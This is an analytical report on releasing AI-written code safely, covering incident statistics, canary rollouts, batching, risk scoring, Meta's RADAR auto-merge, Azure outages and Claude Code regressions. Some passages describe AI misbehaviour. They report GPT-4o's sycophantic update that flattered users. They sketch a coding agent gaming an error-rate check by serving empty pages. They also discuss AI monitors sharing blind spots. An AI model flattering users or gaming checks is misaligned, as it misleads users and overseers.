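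The rise in incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with Faros's other figures. Faros reports 54% more bugs per developer and 28.7% more bugs per pull request, which implies that each developer merged about 20% more pull requests. If incidents per pull request had also more than tripled, monthly incidents would have roughly quadrupled, but Faros reports a 57.9% increase. Both incident figures can be correct if they are averages across different teams. For example, a small team that goes from one incident to ten adds few incidents to the total but can greatly raise an average of percentage increases.

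Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* uses newer data and reports an increase of only 14.5% in incidents per pull request. Faros says this suggests that the quality of individual changes has largely stabilised. If Faros measured both increases from the same starting point, most of the deterioration has disappeared. If the 14.5% came on top of the earlier 242.7% rise, the ratio is now almost four times its original level. Either way, the 242.7% figure is a poor guide to how often a typical AI-written change fails.

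Some articles attribute the Faros numbers to DORA, probably because Faros also tracks "DORA metrics", a standard set of measures named after the Google programme. Dubach notes that Faros' 2025 edition found those metrics flat and bugs up by 9%, whereas DORA's own 2025 survey associated AI use with more instability.

New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 technology leaders. According to Faros's summary, 78% of organisations saw production incidents increase, and 74% of the leaders said that at least a quarter of their AI-generated code needed significant rework. Even if accurate, the incident figure does not show that AI-written changes are riskier, because a company that merges twice as many changes should expect about twice as many incidents even if the risk per change stays the same. New Relic and Faros both have a commercial interest in customers worrying about incidents.

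### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for about six hours. The Financial Times reported on the briefing for an internal meeting about the outages. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), the briefing described a "trend of incidents" over the previous few months with a "high blast radius", and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

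*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to AI from a document before the meeting. In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shopping site's systems, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to deploys affecting the most critical parts of the site.

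Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denies introducing a new approval rule and says the Financial Times corrected some of its original claims.

The two accounts contradict each other on the approval rule, but less on the causes. If an engineer types a command because an AI tool recommended it, the change is AI-assisted even though a person wrote it. Amazon's denial also covers only one week of outages, while the briefing described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon could therefore be right about that week even if AI contributed to the earlier incidents.

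Neither side has published how many AI-assisted changes Amazon made or how many failed. In February, during a separate dispute about an AWS outage, Amazon said it had not seen "compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools". An article in The Register, excerpted in Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, notes that Amazon gave no data outsiders could use to check this.

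Amazon says that in the March incident its systems "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". By that account, its release machinery did not limit the effects of the mistake well enough, whoever or whatever was responsible.

### What the numbers leave out

Without company records like those Tran and colleagues used, it is often hard to tell which code came from AI. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) points out that developers mix AI-written and human-written lines in the same files and do not always label them. Code that researchers count as human may include suggestions pasted from a chatbot. If AI-written code does fail more often, counting some of it as human makes the difference look smaller than it is.

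Developers who use AI heavily also differ from those who do not. In the company studied by He and colleagues, early AI adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers, so they might have produced fewer faults even without AI. Developers may also give agents easier or safer work, which would make agent-written changes look better than they are.

An experiment would normally solve this by assigning some developers to work without AI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has found such assignments increasingly difficult in its studies of developers' speed. According to O'Reilly, the most enthusiastic users will no longer work without AI, so they cannot serve as a control group.

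The delay between merging a change and reverting it can also make a growing company's failure rate look too low. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes in March and 2,000 in April, and 2% of all changes are faulty and get reverted a month later. The 20 reverts in April are only 1% of April's changes, although the failure rate is still 2%. The effect was probably small at the company He and colleagues studied, where volume grew by about 9% a month on average. A larger problem is that revert rates miss faults nobody has found yet. Microsoft's server fix of July 2026, which contained a bug, would have counted as a success for its first three months.

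Some problems never lead to a revert. Tran and colleagues found that AI-generated C++ increased the use of computing resources by 5–8%, even though developers reverted it slightly less often.

### What a decisive study would record

A company that can't find enough developers willing to work without AI could randomise review instead. Agents would write code as they do now, and the company would randomly choose which lower-risk changes a person reads closely before the merge. Every change would go through the same canary and staged rollout. If these release checks make up for missing review, the unreviewed changes should do about as much harm as the reviewed ones.

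For each change, the company would need to record:

- which lines an agent wrote, logged at the time of writing
- whether a person read the change, how long they spent on it and what they corrected
- what found any later fault, such as a canary, a test or a customer, and how far the rollout had gone by then
- how the team undid the change and how long that took
- how many requests failed, and any wrong payments, lost data or other harm that a rollback could not reverse
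- any fault that engineers traced back to the change over the following year

The formula for the size of a canary gives a rough estimate of how many changes such a study would need. Suppose one reviewed change in 1,000 causes an incident. To detect a doubling of that rate among unreviewed changes, the company would need about 23,500 changes in each group. The company He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect enough in about seven months if all of them were suitable. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 3.3 million changes across both groups, nearly as many as Tran and colleagues analysed from a full year at a much larger company. Either sample would need to be larger in practice, because changes to the same service often fail together.

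## What happens when many more changes are released at once

A company that merges more AI-written code has more rollouts to watch, even if each change is no more likely to fail than before. The increase depends on how much of the new code reaches production.

### How much of the extra code reaches release

The largest published number comes from Vercel, whose chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said in June 2026 that the platform handled about six million deployments a day and that coding agents started more than half of them, according to paddo. Vercel says the agents' share was under 3% six months earlier. But the count includes previews, temporary copies of a site that Vercel builds for every commit so that someone can look at a change before it goes live. An agent that tries ten versions of a page may therefore start ten deployments and release only one version.

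The agents' share of deployments can also jump while the total rises much less. Suppose people start 97 deployments and agents start 3. If agents then start 97 and people still start 97, agent-started deployments rise 32-fold, but the total rises only from 100 to 194. Vercel (2026) reports that agent-started deployments rose 28-fold in 12 months, while the number of new projects doubled.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, is a better guide. It matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows its estimates for developers who use autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone.

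| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of commits rose by 180%, but the number of releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a release.

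However, a release in this study is a packaged version with a number and a list of changes, and the data leave out most software that companies build for internal use. An online service may deploy every merged change without publishing a package, so the growth in changes going through its canary releases is probably closer to the 2.5-fold increase in pull requests. For software published in versions, the figures suggest that each release now contains nearly twice as many pull requests and about 13 times as many lines.

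Meta's figures are lower. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that changes per developer rose 51% in a year and attribute over 80% of the rise to agents. The average change that a person merged also doubled in length.

### More rollouts at the same time

Little's law, a result from the theory of queues, gives the average number of changes that are partway through a rollout:

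changes in rollout = changes started per day × days each rollout takes

The table assumes a two-day rollout. The middle row is the growth in pull requests that Demirer and colleagues found, and the last row is a tenfold increase, which is larger than any measured in these sources.

| Changes started per day | In rollout at once | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 780 |
| 50 | 100 | 4,950 |
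| 200 | 400 | 79,800 |

The pairs matter because two changes that are harmless alone can do damage together. One change might make a page query the database twice as often, and another might remove the cache that was absorbing those queries. In most pairs, the changes don't affect each other. If one pair in 100,000 is harmful, a service with 40 changes in rollout has a harmful pair less than 1% of the time, and a service with 400 has one more than half the time.

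Overlapping rollouts also make it harder to tell which change caused a fault. Engineers usually look first at whatever changed just before the fault appeared. If each rollout has six stages, 20 changes a day produce a new stage every 12 minutes on average, so when a fault appears within ten minutes of the stage that caused it, engineers have about one stage to check. With 200 changes a day, a new stage begins every 72 seconds on average, and they have about eight to check. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta can blame the wrong change for an incident when several merge close together.

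False alarms increase in proportion to the number of rollouts. If 2% of harmless rollouts fail a health check, 1,000 rollouts a day produce about 20 false alarms, which take engineers ten hours to investigate at half an hour each. If 0.5% of the changes are faulty and the checks catch four in five of those, engineers also see four real alarms a day. The ratio of false to real alarms would be the same with 100 rollouts a day, but a team that looks carefully at two false alarms a day may start dismissing alarms when there are 20.

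KL and colleagues add that false alarms at Meta delay releases and leave more of production partway between versions. By Little's law, more rollouts overlap when each takes longer, so false alarms also make real faults harder to trace.

### Batches and the search for the faulty change

A service that runs hour-long canaries one at a time has to bundle its changes to release 200 a day. If each change has a 0.5% chance of being faulty, the chance that a batch of n changes contains no faulty changes is 0.995ⁿ.

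When a batch fails, the team can look for the faulty change by repeatedly halving the batch. It rolls back the whole batch, then releases only the half that merged first. If that canary fails, the faulty change is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. The team keeps halving the suspect group until one change is left. Finding one change among 100 takes about seven rounds, because seven halvings can separate up to 128 changes. The changes have to stay in merge order because later ones may not work without earlier ones. This order also means that if two changes are harmful only together, the search ends at the later one.

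| Changes per batch | Chance the batch is clean | Rounds to find one faulty change | Canary hours needed per day, including searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | None | 200 |
| 20 | 90% | 5 | About 15 |
| 100 | 61% | 7 | About 8 |

The last column shows why a busy team batches its changes even though large batches often fail. A batch of 100 needs a search about two times in five, yet the searches take far less canary time than testing 200 changes separately. But one faulty change in a batch of 100 delays the 99 harmless ones by seven hours. If each round needs a 12-hour bake time, the search takes three and a half days, and 700 more changes arrive in the meantime.

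The search also depends on every canary result being correct. A test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate is right about 87.5% of the time when the fault is equally likely to be in either half, so the chance of seven correct results in a row is only 39%. This hardly matters for a crash, which the test will almost never miss. But if the fault causes only a small rise in the error rate, the search will more often than not end at a harmless change unless the team collects more data in each round.

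These calculations treat faults as independent, but faults in a coding agent's changes may not be. If an agent misunderstands an instruction to update date handling in 100 places, it may make the same mistake in 100 changes. Halving would find one of them, and the release would fail again because of the other 99. If the team records which prompt produced each change, it can withdraw all 100 together.

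### How traffic limits the number of canaries

Running several canaries at once would shorten the search for a faulty change, but each canary needs its own traffic. With ten canaries, a team could divide 100 changes into ten groups, find the group that fails, then test its ten changes separately. This takes two rounds instead of the seven needed to find the change by repeated halving with one canary.

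Suppose a service gets 1 million requests an hour and its owner lets unproven code handle at most 5% of them. Each canary needs about 23,500 requests to detect a doubling of the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The team can therefore run about 50 canaries a day, whether it runs two at a time for an hour each or 24 at a time for half a day each. If it releases 200 changes a day, it has to test at least four in each canary. For a service with one request a second, a single canary receiving 5% of its traffic would take more than five days.

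The number of machines can also limit how small a canary can be. Dauginis and Chen explain that a CloudKitchens service with two machines could not start with a canary smaller than 25% of traffic, because the company added one canary machine and one control machine and requests spread evenly over all four. CloudKitchens then changed its routing so that a canary machine could receive a smaller share. A smaller share exposes fewer customers to a bad release, but evidence accumulates more slowly.

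### What teams can do about the volume

Splitting a 600-line change into six parts makes each one easier to read and undo, and if one fails, the team has only 100 lines to search. But it also produces six rollouts instead of one, so six times as many overlap. Small changes also aren't necessarily safe. Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, built a model to predict which changes at Amazon's Prime Video would cause incidents. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.565 when given only the size of each change and 0.809 when given only measures of the code's structure, such as how deeply conditions are nested.

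Giving each change its own flag copes better with the shortage of traffic. If the program assigns users to each flag independently, one user can take part in many comparisons, because every other new feature is about equally common among users with and without the flag being tested. But with 40 flags each on for 5% of users, 87% of users have at least one unproven feature. With 400 flags, nearly everyone does, and the average user has 20. Taking a dozen measurements for each of 400 flags also means 4,800 tests, of which about 240 would fail by chance at the 5% level. Flags suit separate features that users can see, but help little with edits to code that many features share.

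Splitting a program into separately deployed services makes a faulty change easier to find when the fault stays inside one service. If 400 changes in rollout are spread evenly over 50 services, each service has eight, and only 1,400 of the 79,800 possible pairs of changes are within the same service. The other pairs are still in production together, though most are unrelated. KL and colleagues say that the most harmful regressions often cross service boundaries. A small service also tends to have less traffic, so its canary takes longer.

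Automatic rollback shortens the time that users spend on a bad version. The payments company Stripe released its payment systems 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, with reliability above 99.999%, according to paddo. Stripe did not say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms. They averaged about three a day, so ten times as many releases would lead to about 30 a day at the same rate. After each one, somebody must decide whether to repair the change, try it again or drop it.

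An agent could make those decisions, but it should not have unlimited attempts. If a canary misses a particular fault 20% of the time, an agent that keeps resubmitting the same faulty change has a 67% chance of getting it through within five tries. The release system can prevent this by combining the evidence from all attempts, or by sending a change to a person after its second failure.

Matching bake time to risk does the most to reduce overlap, if the company can tell which changes are risky. Suppose a service starts 200 changes a day. If every change bakes for two days, 400 are in rollout at once. If the riskiest 10% bake for five days and the rest for half a day, the average is just under one day and 190 are in rollout at once, while the riskiest changes are watched for more than twice as long.

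### Scoring changes by risk

Meta has been predicting which changes will cause trouble for several years, at first to relax its code freezes, the periods such as Black Friday when it stopped merging. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how release engineers once judged which changes were risky. Later, experts listed the risky folders, and then Meta adopted a statistical formula. It used about a dozen facts about a change, including the number of files, the author's experience and whether a file had figured in an earlier incident. None of these facts described what the code change did, so a change that only edited a comment might score as risky because of the file it was in.

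Abreu and colleagues tried language models as an alternative. For their best one, they took a publicly available coding model and trained it on Meta's code and its change history, then on past changes labelled 1 if they had caused a severe incident and 0 if not. A new change's risk score is the probability that the model assigns to the label 1.

They tested it on 181,052 later changes, which included 305 that caused severe incidents. The last column below is calculated from their results.

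| Riskiest changes held back | Incidents caught by the formula | Incidents caught by the language model | Changes held per incident caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

The language model did worse than the formula before it was trained on labelled incidents. After that training, it was clearly better than the formula at picking out the worst few percent of changes, but only slightly better at dividing changes into a safer and a riskier half.

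If each block takes an engineer a day to resolve, blocking 113 changes to stop one incident uses 113 days of engineering time. If the score only lengthens the bake time, the 112 harmless changes arrive a little later and nobody has to do anything. A score of this quality is therefore more useful for setting the pace of rollouts than for blocking merges. A longer bake helps only if it reveals the fault, and Abreu and colleagues tested their model only on past changes. They also trained it on incidents that people had noticed and traced to a change, and on code from 2022 and 2023, before agents wrote much of it.

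Amazon's Prime Video has a similar problem because it stops all deployments during big live sports matches. Kurup and colleagues took a less direct approach than Meta. Their system uses a language model to measure features of each change, such as its complexity, then makes a prediction from those features with XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees. It uses no information about the developer.

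The data contained 2,980 changes, of which 149 had caused incidents. Amazon engineers must write a report after an incident and link the changes responsible, and experts checked these links by hand. XGBoost caught 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given six examples and asked directly for a verdict, it caught 78%, but only 16% of the changes it flagged were risky. If 50 of every 1,000 daily changes were risky, XGBoost would flag about 43 changes a day for engineers to check, and Claude would flag about 250.

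The 93% figure may not hold in practice. It is based on 149 risky changes, it fell to 69% on a public set of open-source projects, and Amazon has not yet run its planned live trial. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed company where risk-based rules have already replaced code freezes for tens of thousands of changes a day.

### Merging without a human reader

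Meta now also uses its risk score to decide which changes can do without human review. For changes from its coding agent, the system that Adams and colleagues describe, called RADAR, works as follows:

1. RADAR checks the record of the stored prompt that the agent worked from, such as one for removing unused code. In the last 60 days, that prompt's changes must have caused no production incidents and few reverts.
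2. The change must have a low risk score. By default it has to be among the safest 20% of changes, or the safest 50% if its prompt has a strong record.
3. A second language model reads the change. It must place every part in a safe category, such as added tests or tidying that leaves behaviour alone, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
4. After a delay in which a person can still object, RADAR merges the change, which then goes through the usual canary and staged rollout.

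Each prompt also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. The limit matters because one bad prompt can cause the same mistake in every change it produces.

RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes, some of them written by people, and merged over 331,000. Meta reverted these changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and they caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Experts who examined the incidents did not think a human reviewer would have detected any of them.

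Selection could explain most of this difference, since RADAR takes the changes that already looked safest. In the 2024 test, the safer half of changes caused about an eighth as many incidents as the riskier half, with no AI reviewer involved. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and prompts with a bad record. The results are good evidence that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble, but weaker evidence that the AI reviewer is the reason, because Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. When Meta widened the limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, Adams and colleagues saw no loss of safety, but report no statistical test.

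Arthur Viegers of Cursor, which sells a coding agent, said at a Vercel conference that two other companies, Shopify and Amplitude, automatically review and merge 60–70% of their low-risk pull requests. A person still reviews changes to the sign-in code, even if they are only two lines long.

### Health checks that adjust themselves

If the number of rollouts grows faster than the number of engineers, people or software still have to keep the health checks accurate. Meta is testing a model for this on about 5% of its services. The model combines many small decision trees, as XGBoost does, and is not a language model. It uses the recent history of the checks, how much the measurements vary, the size of the deploy and the type of service to predict how likely a deploy is to fail. Meta uses these predictions to recommend limits for the checks.

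KL and colleagues report that the recommended limits were 30% less tight and caught the same share of known faults. Looser limits should mean fewer false alarms, but the researchers do not report how many fewer. Service owners do not have the tool yet. In the long run, Meta wants them to step in only when they create a service or change its structure.

Meta is also extending its checks to report how badly a measurement failed and how much of the service the failure covered. A release system could then pause after a narrow failure on a few machines and roll back immediately after a large one. Many false alarms would then cause a pause instead of a rollback, since failures due to chance are usually narrow.

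The tuning model learns from faults that Meta has already recognised. If coding agents make a new kind of mistake that nobody has labelled, the replayed history cannot show whether the looser limits would miss it.

### When related models write, measure and judge

A company could use AI for the whole process, with one model writing the change, another choosing what to measure and a third deciding whether the rollout continues. None of the companies above has reported doing all of this, but several do parts of it. At Meta, language models write and review some changes, but numerical health checks still determine whether a rollout continues. CloudKitchens uses a language model to label most canary results as right or wrong, while people label a random sample. Vercel's agents investigate production faults by reading logs and source code, then test repairs, which a person must approve.

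All three models could make the same mistake. Suppose a shop's internal documentation says that the program records store credit in cents, but the program switched to dollars last year. The first model rewrites the code for returned goods and records a $50 credit as 5,000, so the customer gets $5,000. The second model reads the same documentation and adds a check that fails if the average credit exceeds 10,000, which is meant to be $100. The canary's average is 5,000, so the check passes. The third model finds that the control's average is only 50, consults the documentation and concludes that the new version has corrected an old error.

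A model from a different company would probably have made the same mistake here, because it would have read the same document. Related models may also share errors from their training, which good documentation would not prevent.

A shared error can undo much of the benefit of a second check. Suppose the chosen measurements miss 10% of faults, and the judging model, which also reads the code and the logs, misses 10% as well. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. But if half of each one's misses come from the same misunderstanding, about 5% get past both, even though each check still catches 90% of faults when tested alone.

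Nobody has published a measurement of this overlap for release decisions. Adams and colleagues do not test whether Meta's writing and reviewing models miss the same faults. A company could measure the overlap by planting 200 known faults in copies of its services that run on shadow traffic. At the miss rates above, about two faults would get past both checks if the misses were independent, and about ten would if half the misses were shared.

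The planted faults should come from people or past incidents, because a related model might plant only the kinds of fault it can recognise. For the same reason, someone outside the engineering team should choose a few measurements that the agents cannot edit. In the store-credit example, the finance department's total for credits issued would have risen sharply within the first hour.

The company could also let the judging model stop a rollout but never overrule a failed numerical check. The hundredfold rise in credits would then have failed a comparison with the control and gone to a person. But people would also receive every false alarm, 20 a day in the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts. A company without enough engineers to investigate them has a strong reason to let the model dismiss them.

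## Faults that appear slowly or in measures nobody compares

A change can pass every health check at every stage and still do harm that nobody notices until the rollout is over. Some faults take time to build up, as when a program uses up its memory, wrong records accumulate, or the storage bill grows. Others do harm from the first request, but to things no health check measures, such as security, the quality of an AI product's answers, or how easily engineers can change the code later. A longer bake time can expose a slow fault, but it won't reveal a security hole that nobody is testing for.

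### A memory leak that passes a one-day watch

Suppose each server has 16 GB of memory and runs a program that normally uses 4 GB. A new version fails to free some memory after each request, so its memory use grows by 4 GB a day and it crashes after 72 hours. The team watches the canary for 24 hours, checking for errors, delays and memory use above 90%. The new version passes because it is using only 8 GB, and the team installs it everywhere. Two days later the canary machines crash, and a day after that all the others do.

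A crash on the canary machines gives the team a day's warning, but only if someone still connects those machines with the release. Many systems restart a crashed program automatically, so a few crashes on a few machines can look like random failures.

This leak was detectable on the first day. After six hours the canary was using 5 GB and a fresh control 4 GB, and the gap was growing steadily. Comparing the two would have caught it, and so would extending the trend to estimate when memory would run out. The team's check measured only how much memory was in use, not how fast that amount was rising.

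Frequent deploys can hide a memory leak, because each one restarts the program and frees its memory. If a leak takes 72 hours to exhaust a machine's memory, a team that deploys every day won't see it cause a crash. When the team stops deploying over a long holiday weekend, the leak brings down every machine on the third day. If the leak has been in production for weeks, engineers have weeks of changes to search for the cause.

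Rising costs can take even longer to appear. If a new version stores 10 terabytes of logs a day at $0.02 per gigabyte per month and never deletes them, each day adds $200 to the monthly bill. The bill has risen by only $1,400 after a week, but by $73,000 after a year.

### How Gandalf traces a late fault to a rollout

When a machine crashes 30 hours after an update, other updates have often reached it in the meantime. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, describe how Microsoft's cloud, Azure, deals with this. Azure had more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received several in one day. Gandalf, the most detailed published system for catching delayed faults, works as follows:

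1. It groups error messages that mean the same thing and uses the past 30 days to forecast how many of each to expect. A count more than four standard deviations from the forecast is an anomaly.
2. For each fault on a machine, it counts a vote against every component updated there beforehand. It counts a veto in favour of every component updated there afterwards, because an update cannot cause a fault that was already happening.
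3. It turns the votes and vetoes into a score for each component, giving more weight to faults that came soon after the update.
4. It drops a suspect if less than 80% of the machines with the fault had the fault during that component's rollout.
5. It blames the component with the highest score, after reducing the scores of older rollouts.
6. A classifier, trained on earlier cases, looks at how many machines, clusters and customers the fault affects and decides whether to stop the rollout.

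The score in step 3 is a sum over four overlapping windows of time:

score = sum of weight × log[(votes − vetoes + 1) ÷ (vetoes + 1)]

The windows are the first hour after the update, with a weight of 8, the first 24 hours (4), the first 72 hours (2) and the whole period since the update (1). A window counts only if it has more votes than vetoes. A fault in the first hour falls into all four windows, so the weights add up:

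| Time from update to fault | Total weight |
|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 15 |
| 1 to 24 hours | 7 |
| 24 to 72 hours | 3 |
| Over 72 hours | 1 |

Suppose 20 machines crash 30 hours after an update, and none had crashed in the same way during the 72 hours before it. With natural logarithms, the update scores 3 × ln(21), or 9.1. If the crashes had come in the first hour, it would have scored 45.7. If five machines had been crashing before the update, the score would fall from 9.1 to 2.9.

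Gandalf runs two analyses. One covers the hour before and the hour after each update and reaches a decision in about five minutes. The other covers 30 days and takes about three hours, and it can stop a rollout at any point in that period. In one case, machines in a canary region crashed between 24 and 72 hours after an update to their networking software. The update's script had missed one version of the hardware, which left old firmware running with a new driver. Gandalf correctly traced the crashes to this update, although many others were rolling out on the same clusters.

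Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on customers' machines and their hosts. Its precision was 92.4%, so about one alarm in 13 was false. Li and colleagues also report 100% recall, by which they mean that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults could have got through.

For the services that customers use to create and manage machines, the published recall is 99.8%, which also looks too high. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. If each true alarm was a separate fault, it caught 37 of 39 real faults, or about 95%. The 99.8% seems to be the share of the 1,200 or so deployments in which Gandalf did not miss a fault. Still, 95% is a good result, particularly since Gandalf also cut deployment time by more than half.

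Gandalf gives more weight to recent changes when identifying the cause of a failure. This makes sense because recent changes usually are the cause, but it makes older faults harder to find. One faulty update deleted an important folder without causing any immediate trouble. When a customer's update to an operating system later touched the missing folder and failed, Gandalf wrongly identified the customer's update as the cause.

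Gandalf also depends on crashes, error messages and failed requests, so it would not detect an invoice with the wrong total. Gandalf's results predate coding agents, and Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* later presents it as one part of a wider set of monitoring tools. Meta's newer checker is better at comparing a canary with its control, but it reports its result at the end of each rollout stage, so catching a fault that appears a week later requires monitoring that is still running.

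### How a bad configuration became the saved good version

A fault that takes five minutes to appear can get through a staged rollout undetected if the stages are short. Azure Front Door sends every customer's settings through a series of stages with health checks. It had an outage of more than eight hours on 29 October 2025, and Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, confirm that the settings that caused it passed every stage.

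The trigger was a particular sequence of changes to a customer's settings. The changes were valid, but they spanned two versions of Microsoft's software and together produced data that its servers could not handle. Microsoft's full review, reposted in Pingoru's *Global issue with Azure FrontDoor CDN* (2025), gives the times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | Microsoft's software generates the bad data |
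| 15:36 | The data reach a pre-production stage, which stays healthy |
| 15:39 | Most of the network has the data |
| 15:41 | Servers begin to crash, starting in pre-production |
| 15:43 | The protection system blocks all further changes |
| 15:45 | The crashes have spread worldwide |

The system waited only about a minute between stages because customers expect a new setting to take effect everywhere within ten minutes. Each server loaded the new data, began using it and reported itself healthy. It then cleaned up the old data, and a bug in that step crashed the process that managed the server. The crash came about five minutes after loading, so a six-minute wait in pre-production would probably have prevented the outage.

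The delay also undermined automatic rollback. When a rollout finishes successfully, the system updates its saved copy of the "last known good" settings, which it uses for automatic rollback. By the time the first server crashed, that copy contained the bad data. For the sake of stability, engineers removed the faulty settings from the latest copy by hand instead of restoring an older one. They began sending out the repaired copy at 17:40, two hours after the crashes started.

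*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slow recovery to a second bug, which had made servers discard their local copies of the settings. Rebuilding the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers from scratch took about 4.5 hours.

A system could avoid saving a bad version by waiting a day before it counts a version as good, but a rollback would then undo a day of customers' changes. Keeping several saved copies of different ages lets engineers choose how far back to roll. Microsoft now lets engineers return to any earlier copy with one click, and it runs some of its own critical services on day-old settings.

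Microsoft also added stages and lengthened the bake time, which raised the time to update the whole network from 5–10 minutes to about 45. The longer wait is a real drawback for a customer trying to block an attack. By March 2026, Microsoft had cut the update time to about 20 minutes.

The more useful repair was to make the fault appear sooner. Servers now finish all their processing before they report themselves healthy, so a fault of this kind should show within ten seconds at each stage. Each server also has a spare process, called the Food Taster, that serves no customers and loads every new setting first. In a January 2026 exercise, engineers deliberately supplied faulty settings. The Food Taster crashed as intended, and the system halted the update within about five seconds, without affecting any customers.

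### AI products that got worse without failing

Error rates are a poor measure of whether an AI product's answers are any good. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described releases that made their products worse while most of their measurements looked normal. These releases were not tests of AI-written code, but they show that the usual checks can miss harm.

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, was reporting on the complaints by 14 April. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes:

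| Change | Released | Undone | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, giving up some quality for speed, and reversed it when users disliked it. Engineers had missed the harm from the other two. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like a vague general decline, and at first Anthropic could not tell them from the normal variation in user feedback.

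The bug came from an attempt to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but it did so again with every new message. The model therefore lost the record of why it had made its earlier edits. The change passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only idle sessions, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

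The bug had a measurable effect. It prevented requests from reusing earlier work, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. A canary that compared usage in resumed sessions might have exposed the bug within a day or two. But someone would have had to think to measure those sessions separately, since they are a minority of all sessions.

Anthropic later had its AI code reviewer re-examine the faulty change with access to all the relevant repositories. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. This was a single bug that the engineers already knew about, but the result suggests that better review can sometimes find a fault with less effort than longer monitoring.

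The instruction to write shorter answers had passed several weeks of internal testing. One test showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Anthropic now plans bake times, broader tests and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce the quality of answers. It says it eventually found the problems because of users' reports.

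In April 2025, OpenAI's measurements favoured an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged them in their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' reactions.

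The rollout took two days. The product it reached had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Two days after the rollout finished, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and the next day began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

A larger or longer A/B test on the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test counted the same ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the more flattering model then scores better in the test.

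Coding agents can create the same problem. Suppose a team asks an agent to reduce a service's error rate, and the agent makes the program return an empty page whenever something goes wrong. The error rate falls, so a health check on errors passes. The team needs at least one measure that was not part of the agent's task, such as how many customers complete an order. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and has committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good.

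### Code that becomes harder to change

A canary release compares how two versions of a program behave, so it cannot measure how easily engineers can change them. Suppose the old version keeps the sales tax rate in one place and the new version has copies of it in 12. Both charge the same tax at the same speed, and all their measurements match. Months later the rate changes, an agent updates 11 of the copies, and some customers pay the wrong tax. By then there is no control left, because everyone has been using and building on the new version.

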